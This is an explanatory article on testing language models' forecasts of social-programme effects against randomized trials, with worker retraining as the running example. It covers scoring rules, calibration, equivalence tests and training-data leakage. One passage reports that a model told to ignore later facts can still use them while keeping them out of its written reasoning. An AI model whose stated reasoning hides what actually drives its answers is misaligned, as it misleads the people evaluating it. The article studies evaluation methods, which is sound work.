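# Checking AI policy advice against randomized trials

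## What a randomized trial can and cannot say about policy advice

A randomized trial assigns people or places to a programme by chance, so that researchers can attribute later differences between the groups to the programme. Economists, charities and government agencies run such trials on job training and many other social programmes. Recently, people have also begun using the trials to check advice from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. Users ask these models whether a programme works and whether a government should pay for it, and a trial is one of the few ways to find out whether the answer was right.

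How much of a model's policy advice a randomized trial can test depends on what the advice contains. Worker retraining is a good example because it is a current policy question with unusually extensive evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes retraining as the most popular policy option for easing labour market disruption from AI. If someone asks a model whether government should pay for retraining and the model says yes, that answer has four parts.

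| Part of the advice | In the retraining case | What a trial can check |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of the effect | Trainees will be likelier to have a job, and will earn more | Most of it, for the programme and people in the trial |
| Forecast of the cost | A place costs a certain sum, and some of it comes back in taxes | Spending during the trial, but not the price of a national programme |
| Judgment about who should gain | Taxpayers should pay so that jobseekers can earn more | Nothing |
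| Choice under uncertainty | Government should start before anyone knows how many jobs AI will remove | Nothing directly |

### How a trial measures an effect

Comparing what people earned before and after a training course can overstate the course's effect. People tend to sign up for retraining just after losing a job or taking a pay cut, when their earnings are unusually low, and many of them would have been earning more a year later without any course. Jacobs and Canedy made a similar comparison in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), using more than 23 million participation records from the main US federal training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. Wage gains accounted for most of the successes they counted, but they warn that these gains may be this kind of "catch-up".

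A control group deals with this problem. Say 2,000 people apply for a course and a lottery offers places to 1,000 of them. The other 1,000 form the control group and carry on as they would have without the course, which may include finding training elsewhere. Both groups contain people at a low point, and both will recover. If 62.5% of the group offered places have jobs two years later, compared with 60% of the control group, the estimated treatment effect (the average difference in an outcome that the programme causes) is 2.5 percentage points.

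The measured effect is only an estimate. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright stress in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that randomization does not make the two groups equal in everything except the programme, and does not guarantee a precise answer. A single lottery can, by chance, put more of the employable applicants in one group. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For a difference between two employment rates, it is roughly the square root of p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂), where p is the employment rate and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. In the example above, it is 2.2 points, almost as large as the estimated effect. Estimates usually fall within two standard errors of the truth, so a course with a true effect of 2.5 points could easily appear in this trial to lower employment by one point or raise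 it by six. Halving the standard error takes four times as many people. A result of 2.5 points from a trial this small would not refute a model's forecast of a five-point gain.

Some of the people who win a place never turn up, and those who do are probably more motivated than those who don't. Comparing only the attenders with the control group would bring back the bias that the lottery removed, so researchers usually compare everyone who received an offer with everyone who did not. This measures the effect of being offered the programme. To estimate the effect of taking it up, they divide by the share who enrolled. If 70% did, an effect of 2.5 points per offer becomes about 3.6 points per trainee. The division is valid only if the offer had no effect on the people who stayed away and nobody in the control group got onto the course. A forecast of 3.6 can therefore agree with a trial result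 of 2.5, and anyone checking a model's answer has to decide beforehand which effect the question was about.

Trials also measure outcomes in different units, such as dollars, test scores and months in work. To compare them, researchers often convert effects into standard deviation (SD) units, which express an effect as a fraction of the outcome's usual spread between people. If annual earnings among a group of jobseekers had a standard deviation of $15,000, a gain of $1,000 would be about 0.07 SD. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022), an Inter-American Development Bank review of 40 programmes for unemployed workers, reported an average effect on wages of 0.08 SD and a rise of 2.6 percentage points in the chance of finding a job. The review was not limited to randomized studies.

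### What the retraining trials found

The most direct evidence on the American question comes from a review that Anthropic published in August 2026, by David Roodman, an independent researcher, and Maxim Massenkoff, an economist at the company. They combined 56 randomized US studies and also drew on experiments from Europe. Being offered a place made a person two to three percentage points more likely to be employed and raised yearly earnings by about $1,000. Each offer cost around $13,000. *No-Regrets Bets* (Fain, 2026), an article for the education and employment news site Work Shift, gives slightly lower figures from the full report, about two points and $800 a year. The $200 difference is a fifth of the larger earnings estimate, and a model's forecast of $900 would be too low by one account and too high by the other.

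These averages come from courses that, according to Work Shift, lasted six months on average and prepared mostly young and low-income jobseekers for work such as nursing assistance, welding and IT support. Roodman and Massenkoff left out apprenticeships, community colleges and vocational tracks in high schools. They caution that the most successful programmes were not designed for skilled professionals, who might need years of retraining to regain their old incomes. An accountant displaced by AI would differ greatly from the typical participant in these trials.

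Results also vary widely around the average. An evaluation of Job Corps, a large federal programme for young people, found essentially no impact. "Sector programmes" are at the other end of the range. They work with employers in a high-demand industry and place people directly in jobs there, and a few have raised pay by $5,000 to $10,000 a year. One of them, Year Up, gives young adults six months of training in IT or financial services followed by a six-month internship. Arnold Ventures' evidence summary (2026) describes a trial of Year Up with 2,544 people at eight urban sites. In the seventh year after random assignment, the group with access to the programme earned $8,251 (30%) more than the control group, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

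But Year Up screens its applicants for motivation, and only people suitable for the programme were randomly assigned. Both groups had passed the same screening, so the comparison is fair, but we can learn little from it about jobseekers whom Year Up would have turned away. Roodman and Massenkoff report that attempts to replicate sector programmes have often failed, partly because it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to track local demand for skills.

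### How much of the cost a trial can check

Researchers can record what a programme spent during a trial and use tax and benefit records to measure how much of the money came back. Roodman and Massenkoff estimate that government recovers more than half of its spending through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments, and that programmes roughly break even overall.

Judging whether training pays for itself requires a guess about how long the gains last. At $1,000 a year, extra earnings would take thirteen years to cover the $13,000 cost, and at $800 a year they would take about sixteen, even without discounting later years. The Year Up follow-up, which is long by the standards of the field, reached year seven.

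Scale is another difficulty. Year Up costs about $28,290 per participant, of which employers pay 59% in return for interns. The trial could not have measured whether employers would pay the same share for twenty times as many interns in a labour market where AI was doing more of the entry-level work. Comparing trainees with a control group also doesn't normally detect losses to outsiders, such as a jobseeker who misses out on a post because a trainee took it.

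### Agreeing on the effect, disagreeing on the policy

If the figures in the Anthropic review are right, and government gets back only part of its money while the programme breaks even once everyone's gains and losses are counted, then retraining moves money from taxpayers to trainees at about a dollar for a dollar. People who think an extra dollar does more good for a low-income jobseeker than for the average taxpayer have a reason to support it, while those who value every dollar equally have no particular reason to. Others might also want to help the jobseeker but prefer to send a cheque. A larger trial would not settle this disagreement, because none of these positions depends on a factual error.

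For example, the Roosevelt Institute (2020), a progressive US think tank, draws on the experimental evidence in its report on sectoral training and regards some of the programmes as promising. But it argues that earnings are an imperfect measure of what a job is worth, and that income inequality is too large for training to fix. It prefers programmes that give workers a say in how they are run, which reflects a view about power at work as well as pay.

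In *Why Do Economists Disagree About Policy?*, Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1997) come close to addressing how much of the disagreement among experts is of this kind. In the summer of 1996 they asked labour economists at 40 leading US research universities for their views on ending the federal role in job training and using the savings to cut the deficit. They also asked how much the main federal training programme of the time raised participants' earnings. The median estimates were 7% for women and 2% for men. On average the 65 respondents opposed the proposal, but it was one of the two, out of six, that divided them most.

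Fuchs and his colleagues found that the economists' estimates of the earnings effects, taken alone, explained 8% of the variation in their views on abolition. Their answers to four questions about values, covering income redistribution, efficiency versus equity, and individual versus social responsibility, explained 40%. In a regression that also included values and party allegiance, the effect estimates no longer had a statistically detectable link to views on abolition. Agreement about the effects does not explain this result, because the middle half of the estimates for women spanned eight percentage points.

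Milton Friedman argued the opposite in 1953, that policy disputes mostly result from different predictions. The survey's result for job training, 8 against 40, is evidence against his view, but it is weaker than it looks. Only 39% of the economists approached replied, and the values questions were close to policy questions. Fuchs and colleagues point out that answers to the values questions may also depend on forecasts, since a person may favour redistribution because they expect it to reduce crime or keep families together. A trial of a training course would not test those forecasts either.

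People do disagree in the way Friedman described. Two people who both want displaced workers to earn more can read the same studies and expect very different results from a national programme. One expects gains of several thousand dollars a year because Year Up produced sizable gains at virtually all of its sites. The other gives more weight to Job Corps and the failed replications, and expects almost no gain. A new trial could change both their expectations, at least for the places and people it covered.

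People who expect the same effects can still disagree about the last part of the advice, the choice under uncertainty. Roodman and Massenkoff doubt that any existing programme could meet a large AI shock, and write that the impacts "would not leave a dent in a persistently high unemployment rate". But they want governments and other funders to invest now in testing and expanding the best programmes, because they think nobody will regret having learned how to help workers adapt. Rachel Lipson, a former Biden administration adviser whose paper on early-career workers Fain describes, similarly argues that if the shock turns out to be small, the money will have gone on reforms worth making anyway. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, published in November 2026, also argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not excuse inaction. Lipson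 concedes that governments might pay for training that would have happened anyway, and that job-specific skills can become obsolete, so a more cautious reader could accept every number and still prefer to wait. The choice depends on how bad each mistake would be and how likely the shock is. The existing trials were not run during such a shock and cannot supply its probability.

### Why advice is hard to check in ordinary use

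Even the checkable part of a recommendation usually goes unchecked. Retraining, for example, takes time to pay off. Leung and Pei (2023) used records from Ohio to match unemployed workers who enrolled in further education with similar workers who did not. The enrollees earned less for the first two years and about 6% more in years three and four, though unmeasured differences between the matched groups could account for some of the gap. An official who took a model's advice and checked earnings after eighteen months would conclude that the model had been wrong. By year four, the official may have moved on, and the model will almost certainly have been replaced.

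If the official rejects the advice, no training takes place, so researchers can't observe what it would have done. If the government adopts the programme for everybody at once, there is no control group, so researchers face the same difficulty that Jacobs and Canedy faced with their 23 million records.

Researchers can get around this by using trials that other people are running anyway. They describe a trial to a model, ask it to forecast the treatment effect, and compare the forecast with the result. The Year Up trial would be a poor choice. Its findings have been public for years, so a model may reproduce them from its training data, which is one form of leakage. A cleaner test uses a trial whose results appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

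Pre-registration makes such tests much easier. Many research teams file a public, dated description of their study before they know the results, often with a detailed pre-analysis plan that names the outcomes they will measure and the comparisons they will make. This was originally meant to stop researchers from measuring twenty outcomes and reporting only the one that came out well. Anyone checking a model can also use the document to ask it a precise question without revealing the answer.

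## How to score a forecast of a trial result

Suppose a model forecasts that three training courses will raise employment by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, and the true effects are 1, 2 and 3. An official using these forecasts would correctly pick the best course, but would expect twice the true benefit when deciding whether each course was worth its price. The forecasts are perfect if accuracy is measured by correlation, as it often is, but no better than predicting zero effect for every course if it is measured by average error.

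### Correlation, error and skill

Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the forecasts and the effects follow a straight line. Here it is 1. Forecasts of 11, 12 and 13 would also score 1, because multiplying every forecast by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the correlation unchanged. According to *Forecast verification*, an online guide written by meteorologists, forecasts with large errors can still correlate well with what happened. Language models have shown this pattern. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe two large comparisons between human participants and models standing in for them. The models' effects correlated with the human effects at roughly 0.5 and 0.85, but in both comparisons the models overestimated how strongly people would respond.

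Absolute error is the gap between a forecast and the effect, whatever its direction. The gaps in the example are 1, 2 and 3 points, so the mean absolute error is 2. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each gap before averaging, which gives (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or 4.67. Squaring makes large misses count for much more. If one forecaster misses by 2 points three times and another is exactly right twice and then misses by 6, both have a mean absolute error of 2, but their MSEs are 4 and 12. Researchers also report the median absolute error, which favours the second forecaster because it is 2 for the first and 0 for the second. MSE suits decisions in which one big mistake does more harm than several small ones.

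None of these numbers means much without a comparison. The meteorologists' guide gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and of little use to anyone. For social programmes, the counterpart is the zero forecast, which predicts no effect for every programme. It requires no knowledge, and since many programmes achieve little, it can be fairly accurate. Skill measures the improvement over it:

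skill = 1 − (MSE of the forecasts ÷ MSE of the zero forecast)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and a forecaster who does worse than predicting no effect has negative skill. Predicting no effect for the three courses gives errors of 1, 2 and 3 points. The doubled forecasts have errors of the same size, so their skill is 0. The table compares them with some alternatives, using the same true effects of 1, 2 and 3.

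| Forecasts | Correlation | Mean absolute error | MSE | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6 (double the truth) | 1 | 2 | 4.67 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0 (zero forecast) | Undefined | 2 | 4.67 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 2 (the average effect) | Undefined | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 1, 2, 3 (the first row, halved) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Someone who knew only that such courses add about 2 points on average would have a skill of 0.86 without being able to tell one course from another. The zero forecast is therefore easy to beat when most of the programmes have an effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, adds a harder baseline, which predicts for each paper the average effect found in all the others. She notes that this baseline may be slightly too hard because it uses results that nobody had when the forecasts were made.

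Cruder scores need baselines too. One common score is how often a forecaster gets the direction of an effect right. *Predictive Credit* (2026) describes a set of 111 directional forecasts about machine-learning experiments, 109 of which predicted an improvement. Always predicting improvement would have scored almost the same. Agreement on statistical significance has a similar weakness. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A forecaster who called every effect significant would never miss one that was significant in people, but would be wrong about all the others.

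The last row of the table shows that a consistent exaggeration is easy to fix. Researchers fit a line to past results and forecasts, then multiply new forecasts by its slope, which here is 0.5. They have to estimate the slope from other studies, because otherwise the results they want to forecast would help produce the forecasts. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, did this for predictions by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. They left out one study at a time, and the model's skill rose from 0.10 to 0.66. The higher score is relevant to a research team that can use an archive of past forecasts to rescale new ones, but an official who asks a chatbot about a single programme gets the raw forecast and should go by the lower score.

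### Removing the trial's own error

In a real check, the researcher doesn't know the true effect and can compare the forecast only with a trial's estimate of it. In the previous section's imaginary trial of 2,000 applicants, the estimate had a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, so even a forecast that matched the true effect exactly would typically have missed the estimate by a couple of points.

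If *f* is the forecast, *t* the true effect and *e* the chance error, the trial's result is *t* + *e* and the measured miss is (*f* − *t*) − *e*. Squaring this gives the true squared miss, the squared chance error, and a cross term that averages out to zero if the forecast is independent of the chance error. On average, the measured squared miss is therefore the true one plus the squared standard error, which is about 4.8 for the imaginary trial. If the true effect is 2.5 points, a perfect forecast will have an average measured squared miss of 4.8, and a forecast of 5 will have one of 6.25 + 4.8, or about 11. The perfect forecast looks only a little over twice as good as the other, even though it has no error.

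Vivalt's correction subtracts the squared standard error from each squared miss before averaging:

adjusted MSE = Σ wᵢ [(fᵢ − rᵢ)² − SEᵢ²]

Here *r* is the reported result and the weights *w* add up to one. For a single trial, the corrected squared error can be negative, as when a forecast of 3 and a result of 2.5 give 0.25 − 4.8, so only the average over many trials is meaningful. On a given set of questions, the correction lowers every forecaster's MSE by the same amount, including that of the zero forecast, so it cannot change the ranking, but it does change the skill. In Vivalt's latest sample, it subtracts 0.009 from both the best model's MSE and the zero forecast's, which raises the model's skill from 0.50 to 0.62.

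The weights matter because one paper may supply dozens of questions and another only one. Suppose a model has a squared error of 0.01 on each of nine questions from one paper and 0.11 on the only question from another. Counting all questions equally gives an MSE of 0.02, and counting the two papers equally gives 0.06. Vivalt counts papers equally in the main results. This seems the better choice, since a model that gets a programme wrong will probably mispredict all its outcomes, which makes nine such errors closer to one piece of evidence than to nine.

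Weather forecasters have the same problem because rain gauges can be faulty. According to the meteorologists' guide, they mostly ignore it, which is reasonable when the errors in the observations are much smaller than those in the forecasts. In social trials, the errors in the observations are often too large to ignore. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) shows that uncorrected scores vary with the quality of the observations and can hide real changes in a forecaster's performance. If one year's trials have a standard error of 0.10 SD and the next year's have 0.05, the amount that chance adds to the MSE falls from 0.01 to 0.0025, so an unchanged model will appear to have improved. Chance error also limits the correlation between forecasts and reported results. When it is as large as the real variation between programmes, even perfect forecasts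 of the true effects will correlate with the reported results at only 0.71.

The correction requires standard errors, which Vivalt had for 934 of her 1,459 questions. It removes chance error but not bias, such as the bias in a trial that lost track of its least successful trainees. It also assumes that the cross term averages out to zero, which fails when a model has memorized the published estimate, because the model then reproduces the chance error along with the effect. Its measured miss will be zero, and after the subtraction it will seem more accurate than a perfect forecaster. A clearly negative adjusted MSE over many trials would be a reason to suspect leakage.

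### Calibration of forecasts and of intervals

People call a forecaster calibrated if the effects it predicts to be 0.2 SD turn out to average 0.2 SD. They also use the word for a forecaster whose 80% intervals contain the result 80% of the time.

The usual way to check the averages is to plot results against forecasts and fit a line, ideally with a slope of 1. The doubled forecasts have a slope of 0.5, and forecasts half as large as the truth would have a slope of 2. The line should also pass through zero, since forecasts that are all 0.1 SD too high still have a slope of 1. Chance error in the trials makes the slope less precise but does not bias it, whereas it does bias the raw MSE.

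Individual forecasts can be far off even when the slope is 1. Suppose a model forecasts an effect of 0.1 SD for each of two programmes, and the measured effects are −0.2 and 0.4. For two others it forecasts 0.3 SD, and the measured effects are 0 and 0.6. The averages are right and the slope is exactly 1, but every forecast is off by 0.3 SD. A funder could rely on this model for the average return across many programmes but would learn little about any one of them.

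Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the result. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news stories, requesting 90% intervals. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1% coverage, short of the 90% target. According to Vivalt, newer models' forecasts of trial results have come much closer to their target coverage.

Forecasters could game a score based on coverage alone by giving an interval from minus infinity to infinity, which always contains the result. They therefore try to "maximize sharpness subject to calibration", where sharpness means narrow intervals. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) takes this principle from the statistician Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues. The interval score that Qin and Andriushchenko build on combines both aims by adding a penalty to the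 interval's width when the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the interval missed. If the result is 0.25 SD, an interval from 0 to 0.20 scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.70, and a wider one from −0.10 to 0.30 scores 0.40. If the result is 0.10 SD, both intervals contain it, so they score only their widths, 0.20 and 0.40.

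An interval for a trial's reported result also has to be wider than one for the true effect, because it must allow for the trial's chance error. Suppose the standard deviation of a forecaster's uncertainty about the true effect and the trial's standard error are both 0.05 SD. A well-calibrated 80% interval for the true effect will then contain the reported result less than two thirds of the time. Vivalt prompted the models to include both kinds of uncertainty. A check that ignores the trial's chance error may wrongly judge a forecaster to be overconfident.

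Wider intervals do not always improve coverage. In the *Predictive Credit* experiments, fuller information made intervals about 21% wider but did not detectably improve coverage, which stayed near 50% against a target of 80%. Among experiments whose outcome was at least 0.01 in either direction, coverage dropped to between 24% and 31%. Intervals that include zero will contain the many outcomes near zero, so an overall coverage rate can hide poor performance on the results people most want to know about.

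Accurate forecasts often come with intervals that are too narrow. In *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which models estimate treatment effects from data, every model's 95% intervals contained the right answer less than 95% of the time. In 72% of the failures, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow. A forecaster can also have about the right coverage when its forecasts are useless. For example, it could ignore the programme descriptions, pick forecasts at random, and give each one the range that contained 80% of past results. Its slope would then be close to zero.

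Yes-or-no forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, had four models estimate the probability that each of 675 late-stage cancer trials would run to completion. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rated a completed trial as more likely to finish than one that stopped early about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But it gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its mean squared error was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from giving every trial the historical completion rate. Rescaling the probabilities reduced the error to 0.148, so the forecasts contained useful information but were far too confident.

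### When predicting nothing passes the test

Some researchers set a pass mark instead of averaging errors, using what is called an equivalence test. They choose a margin, say 0.20 SD, and count a simulation as matching the human result only if the whole 90% interval for the difference between the two fits inside it. Requiring the whole interval to fit allows for chance. Shao and colleagues point out that the zero forecast would also pass on many trials, and that researchers can identify these trials before they run a model.

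The difference between the zero forecast and the human result is simply the human effect, and a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors to either side. The zero forecast therefore passes whenever

|human effect| + 1.645 × standard error < margin

With an effect of 0.05 SD, a standard error of 0.04 and a margin of 0.20, the left side is 0.05 + 0.066 = 0.116, so a forecast of zero effect passes easily. A model's forecast that also passes matches the trial result to within the margin, but it may contain no information about the programme. In Shao and colleagues' reanalysis of GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments, the zero forecast also passed on 42 of the 58 comparisons that GPT-4 passed.

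The second term, 1.645 standard errors, is called the precision floor and is 0.066 in this example. Even a simulation that reproduced the human estimate exactly would have an interval that wide, because adding simulated people doesn't reduce the trial's own uncertainty. No independent prediction can pass with a smaller margin. A trial with two equal groups needs about 540 people in each to bring the floor below 0.10 SD, and about 136 in each to bring it below 0.20 SD.

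A good forecast can pass where the zero forecast fails only if the margin is between the floor and the threshold of 0.116. The width of that range equals the human effect, so with an effect of 0.05 SD the range is very narrow. A trial with an effect of 0.30 SD and the same standard error is much more useful. Its threshold is 0.366, so the zero forecast fails at a margin of 0.20. A fixed forecast of 0.25 misses the effect by 0.05 and passes at that margin, because 0.05 + 0.066 is 0.116, which is less than 0.20.

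Even then, a pass may be luck if the zero forecast only just failed. Shao and colleagues give the example of an effect of 0.118 SD, a standard error of 0.05 and a margin of 0.20, where the zero forecast's threshold is just above the margin. A simulation in which the treatment truly had no effect would pass this test 43% of the time, because small random movements in the right direction would be enough. They calculate that the margin would have to be 0.185 or less for a pass to count as a conventional 5% test of whether the simulation responded to the treatment at all. The zero forecast can also fail because the trial was imprecise. If the effect is 0.05 SD and the standard error is 0.10, the threshold is 0.21, and the zero forecast fails at a margin of 0.20 only because the trial was too small to show that the effect was negligible.

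Some trials that the zero forecast passes should stay in the collection. An official deciding whether to fund a useless programme needs a model that can predict it won't work, and only trials with effects near zero can test that. But if most of the trials had effects near zero, a model that predicted no effect for every programme would have a high pass rate.

### Leakage

A model that has already seen a trial's result can score well on all these measures, even if it remembers the result only vaguely. If it would have forecast 0.05 SD without that memory and the trial found 0.25, its squared error would have been 0.04. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway, to 0.15, the squared error falls to 0.01. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general rule that a memory that closes a share *w* of the gap leaves (1 − *w*)² of the squared error. Closing half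 the gap therefore removes three quarters of the squared error, and closing 30% removes about half. The reduction is largest where the forecast would otherwise have been furthest off, so leakage inflates scores most on surprising results, which are the ones a reader would find most impressive.

The material a researcher gives the model can also contain clues to the result. Trial registries update their entries, and Fezzi found that when a cancer trial stops early, the enrolment figure in its entry is the number of patients recruited by then. The ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone distinguished completed from stopped trials about 76% of the time. Planned enrolment, which is known at the start, did not help distinguish them. Researchers can avoid this problem by using the registration as first filed or by checking what changed later. Vivalt removed figures such as actual student counts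 from the protocols of two studies. She found no main results in the materials given to the models, but could not rule out that some research teams had revised their plans after seeing results.

The strongest defence against leakage in training is to use only results released after the model's knowledge cutoff, with web search turned off. Scores can be much lower on these results. GPT-5.5 distinguished completed from stopped cancer trials 84% of the time in Fezzi's main sample, but 65% of the time among 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after the model's cutoff. Some of the drop may have occurred because the later trials were harder to predict.

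Release dates don't reliably show whether a model could have seen a result, though. Companies may publish more than one cutoff for a model. For Opus 4.6, Vivalt lists May 2025 as the date up to which its knowledge is reliable and August 2025 as the end of its training data. Results can also become public before the paper is released. Vivalt found early findings in seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a programme report, and excluded the papers concerned. In Fezzi's sample, 27 of the 136 trials had finished collecting their main data before 2024, so some outcomes may have been known long before the registry recorded them. The defence also leaves few trials. Only 21 papers in Vivalt's sample came out late enough to test the newest model, GPT-6 Astra.

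Zhang and Stadie show that comparing a model's accuracy on trials from before and after its cutoff cannot measure leakage, because a model legitimately has more information about the period just before its cutoff, and that information then goes out of date. They scored five leading models on questions that were all settled after the cutoffs. Four did significantly better on the earlier questions, which an auditor would have read as leakage. Equal accuracy before and after the cutoff doesn't prove that a test is clean either. Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with another whose training data could not have included the answers, but a suitable one is hard to find. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models trained from scratch on text up to a given year, from 2013 to 2024, but at 1.3 billion parameters each, they are far too small to stand in for a leading model.

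Another defence is a recall probe, which tests whether the model knows the study. Fezzi removed the title and registry number from each cancer trial and asked the models to identify it from the design. They gave the exact eight-digit registry number for between 43% and 69% of the trials, which nobody could do by guessing. Asking the models whether they recognised a trial was useless, because they said yes for at least 89% of them. Probes can work well in other settings. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), a measure of recall for Llama-3.3-70B fell almost to zero in the year after its training data ended.

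A probe can miss a model that has learned the result but cannot name the study. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned does not solve this. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a model's forecasts may still benefit from later facts that it keeps out of its written reasoning. Probes can also raise false alarms. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a test that has the model state a study's published effect and flags any answer within 0.05 SD of it. When most effects are small, a sensible guess will often be that close. The newest model in Vivalt's study had a median error of 0.053 SD on results published after its cutoff, so a rule like this would flag almost half of its forecasts.

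The last defence is to drop the studies that the model forecast best, in case it had seen them, and check whether it still beats the baseline on the rest. Vivalt drops up to half of her papers this way, recalculating the baseline each time, and the models stay ahead. Recalculating is necessary because the easiest papers to forecast may be those with effects near zero, where the baseline also does well. The method works when a model fully remembers a result, but less well when it partly remembers a surprising one. In the example above, leakage cut the squared error from 0.04 to 0.01, but a forecast that is still 0.10 SD off would probably not be among the best, so the study would stay in the sample. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, accordingly treats results from after the cutoff as stronger protection than looking for suspiciously low errors.

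## Forecasts made from trial registrations before results appeared

Vivalt tested six language models on recent economics studies whose results came out after the models' cutoffs. She gave the models each study's registration and any public pre-analysis plan, but no web access, and asked them to forecast the effects. On the newest papers, the best model's squared error was almost half lower than that of a forecast of zero effect.

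These were direct forecasts, meaning each model read a description of the study and estimated the effect itself. Researchers can also have a model answer as each participant, then compute the effect from those answers. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) treats these as separate methods.

### Picking the outcomes of published experiments

An earlier study gave the models a much easier task. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) took 276 field experiments published in leading economics journals between 2000 and 2024 and split their findings into 1,261 short conclusions. Claude 3 Opus wrote two alternatives to each conclusion, one reversing it and one stating that there was no relationship. If an experiment found that housing vouchers reduce employment, the alternatives were that vouchers increase it and that the two are unrelated. An OpenAI model then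 read a description of the experiment and picked one of the three, 20 times per conclusion. GPT-4o picked the true one 75% of the time, and 78% when prompted to first work out what the choice depended on.

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the programmes could get close to 50% by ruling out "no relationship", which is seldom the answer because leading journals mostly publish experiments that found an effect. Always choosing the direction the researchers probably hoped for might do better still. Chen and colleagues report no baseline of this kind. They also removed effect sizes from the conclusions, so that "job training increases income by 30%" became "job training increases income", but an official needs the size to decide whether a course is worth its price.

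The model was right nearly every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong nearly every time on 18%. Much of this split comes from repeating the prompts, since a model that always answers the same prompt in the same way will score either 0% or 100% on each conclusion. The model's consistency was little help in judging whether to believe it. It was right on about 80% of the conclusions it answered consistently (71 out of 89), barely more than its overall accuracy of 78%.

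Chen and colleagues conclude that models struggle with complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their evidence for this is thin. In their regressions, no topic had a detectable link to accuracy by itself, though some did in combination with the tone of the conclusion. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o was more accurate on positive conclusions about ethnicity than on negative ones. The coefficient for ethical dilemmas implies lower accuracy on positive conclusions, but Chen and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in their text. With the better prompt, topic and tone together explained less than 2% of the variation in GPT-4o's accuracy, an amount that chance could easily produce.

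The larger problem is that the results were already public. To check for memorization, Chen and colleagues looked at papers published in 2024, after GPT-4o's cutoff of October 2023, and found higher accuracy there than in any other year. But economists often circulate working papers years before journal publication, so GPT-4o may have been trained on earlier versions of many 2024 papers. Fezzi's study of cancer trials suggests that models can get a lot from memory. Given only a trial's title and registry number, the models distinguished completed trials from stopped ones almost as well as when they had the full design without the enrolment figure, with a gap of at most 1.6 percentage points. Titles give some information about a trial, but far less than the design does.

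### How Vivalt built the test

Vivalt searched the American Economic Association's trial registry and the Open Science Framework, a repository used across the sciences, for studies whose first public findings appeared in 2026. Of 100 candidates, 39 papers met this condition and had detailed enough registrations. All but two used some form of randomization. The exceptions, on school phone bans and on limits to buying sugary drinks with food assistance, compared changes over time between affected and unaffected groups.

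The topics include HIV medication, AI tutoring, discrimination by nursing homes and support for democracy. Two of the experiments tested ways to help or motivate jobseekers, but none tested a retraining course.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the forecasting questions from the registrations and plans, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed them for gaps, duplicates, unclear wording and wrong units. Neither model had the finished papers or information about how Vivalt would score the forecasts. Each question names the treatment, the outcome and the people studied, and where possible the period and the method of analysis. One question is by how many percentage points several versions of a pricing scheme, taken together, would change the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

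| Stage | Questions | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the registrations and plans | 14,103 | 39 |
| Matched to a result in the finished paper | 5,307 | 39 |
| Result convertible to SD units | 3,171 | 39 |
| Result is a treatment effect | 3,068 | 39 |
| Passed the remaining checks | 1,459 | 36 |

About one question in ten was kept. Most of the others could not be answered by a single number in the finished paper. At the last stage, Vivalt dropped 1,549 questions whose matched result might have answered a different question, for example about another treatment arm or time period. The people and models making these checks could not see the forecasts, so they could not favour questions that the forecasters had got right. She also dropped 60 questions about how an effect changes with a continuous characteristic such as age, but leaving them out made almost no difference to the errors.

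The forecasting models received the study documents and the questions. For each question, they gave a mean forecast and a range of percentiles, usually in the outcome's own units. Vivalt converted these to SD units. Each model made forecasts only for papers released after its cutoff, so all six could forecast the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May 2026.

### How accurate the forecasts were

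The table shows the errors on those 862 questions, first with papers weighted equally and then with questions weighted equally. Skill is measured against the zero forecast.

| Forecaster | Cutoff | MSE, papers equal | Skill | MSE, questions equal | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 | 0.47 | 0.0162 | 0.36 |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 | 0.44 | 0.0177 | 0.31 |
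| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 | 0.41 | 0.0166 | 0.35 |
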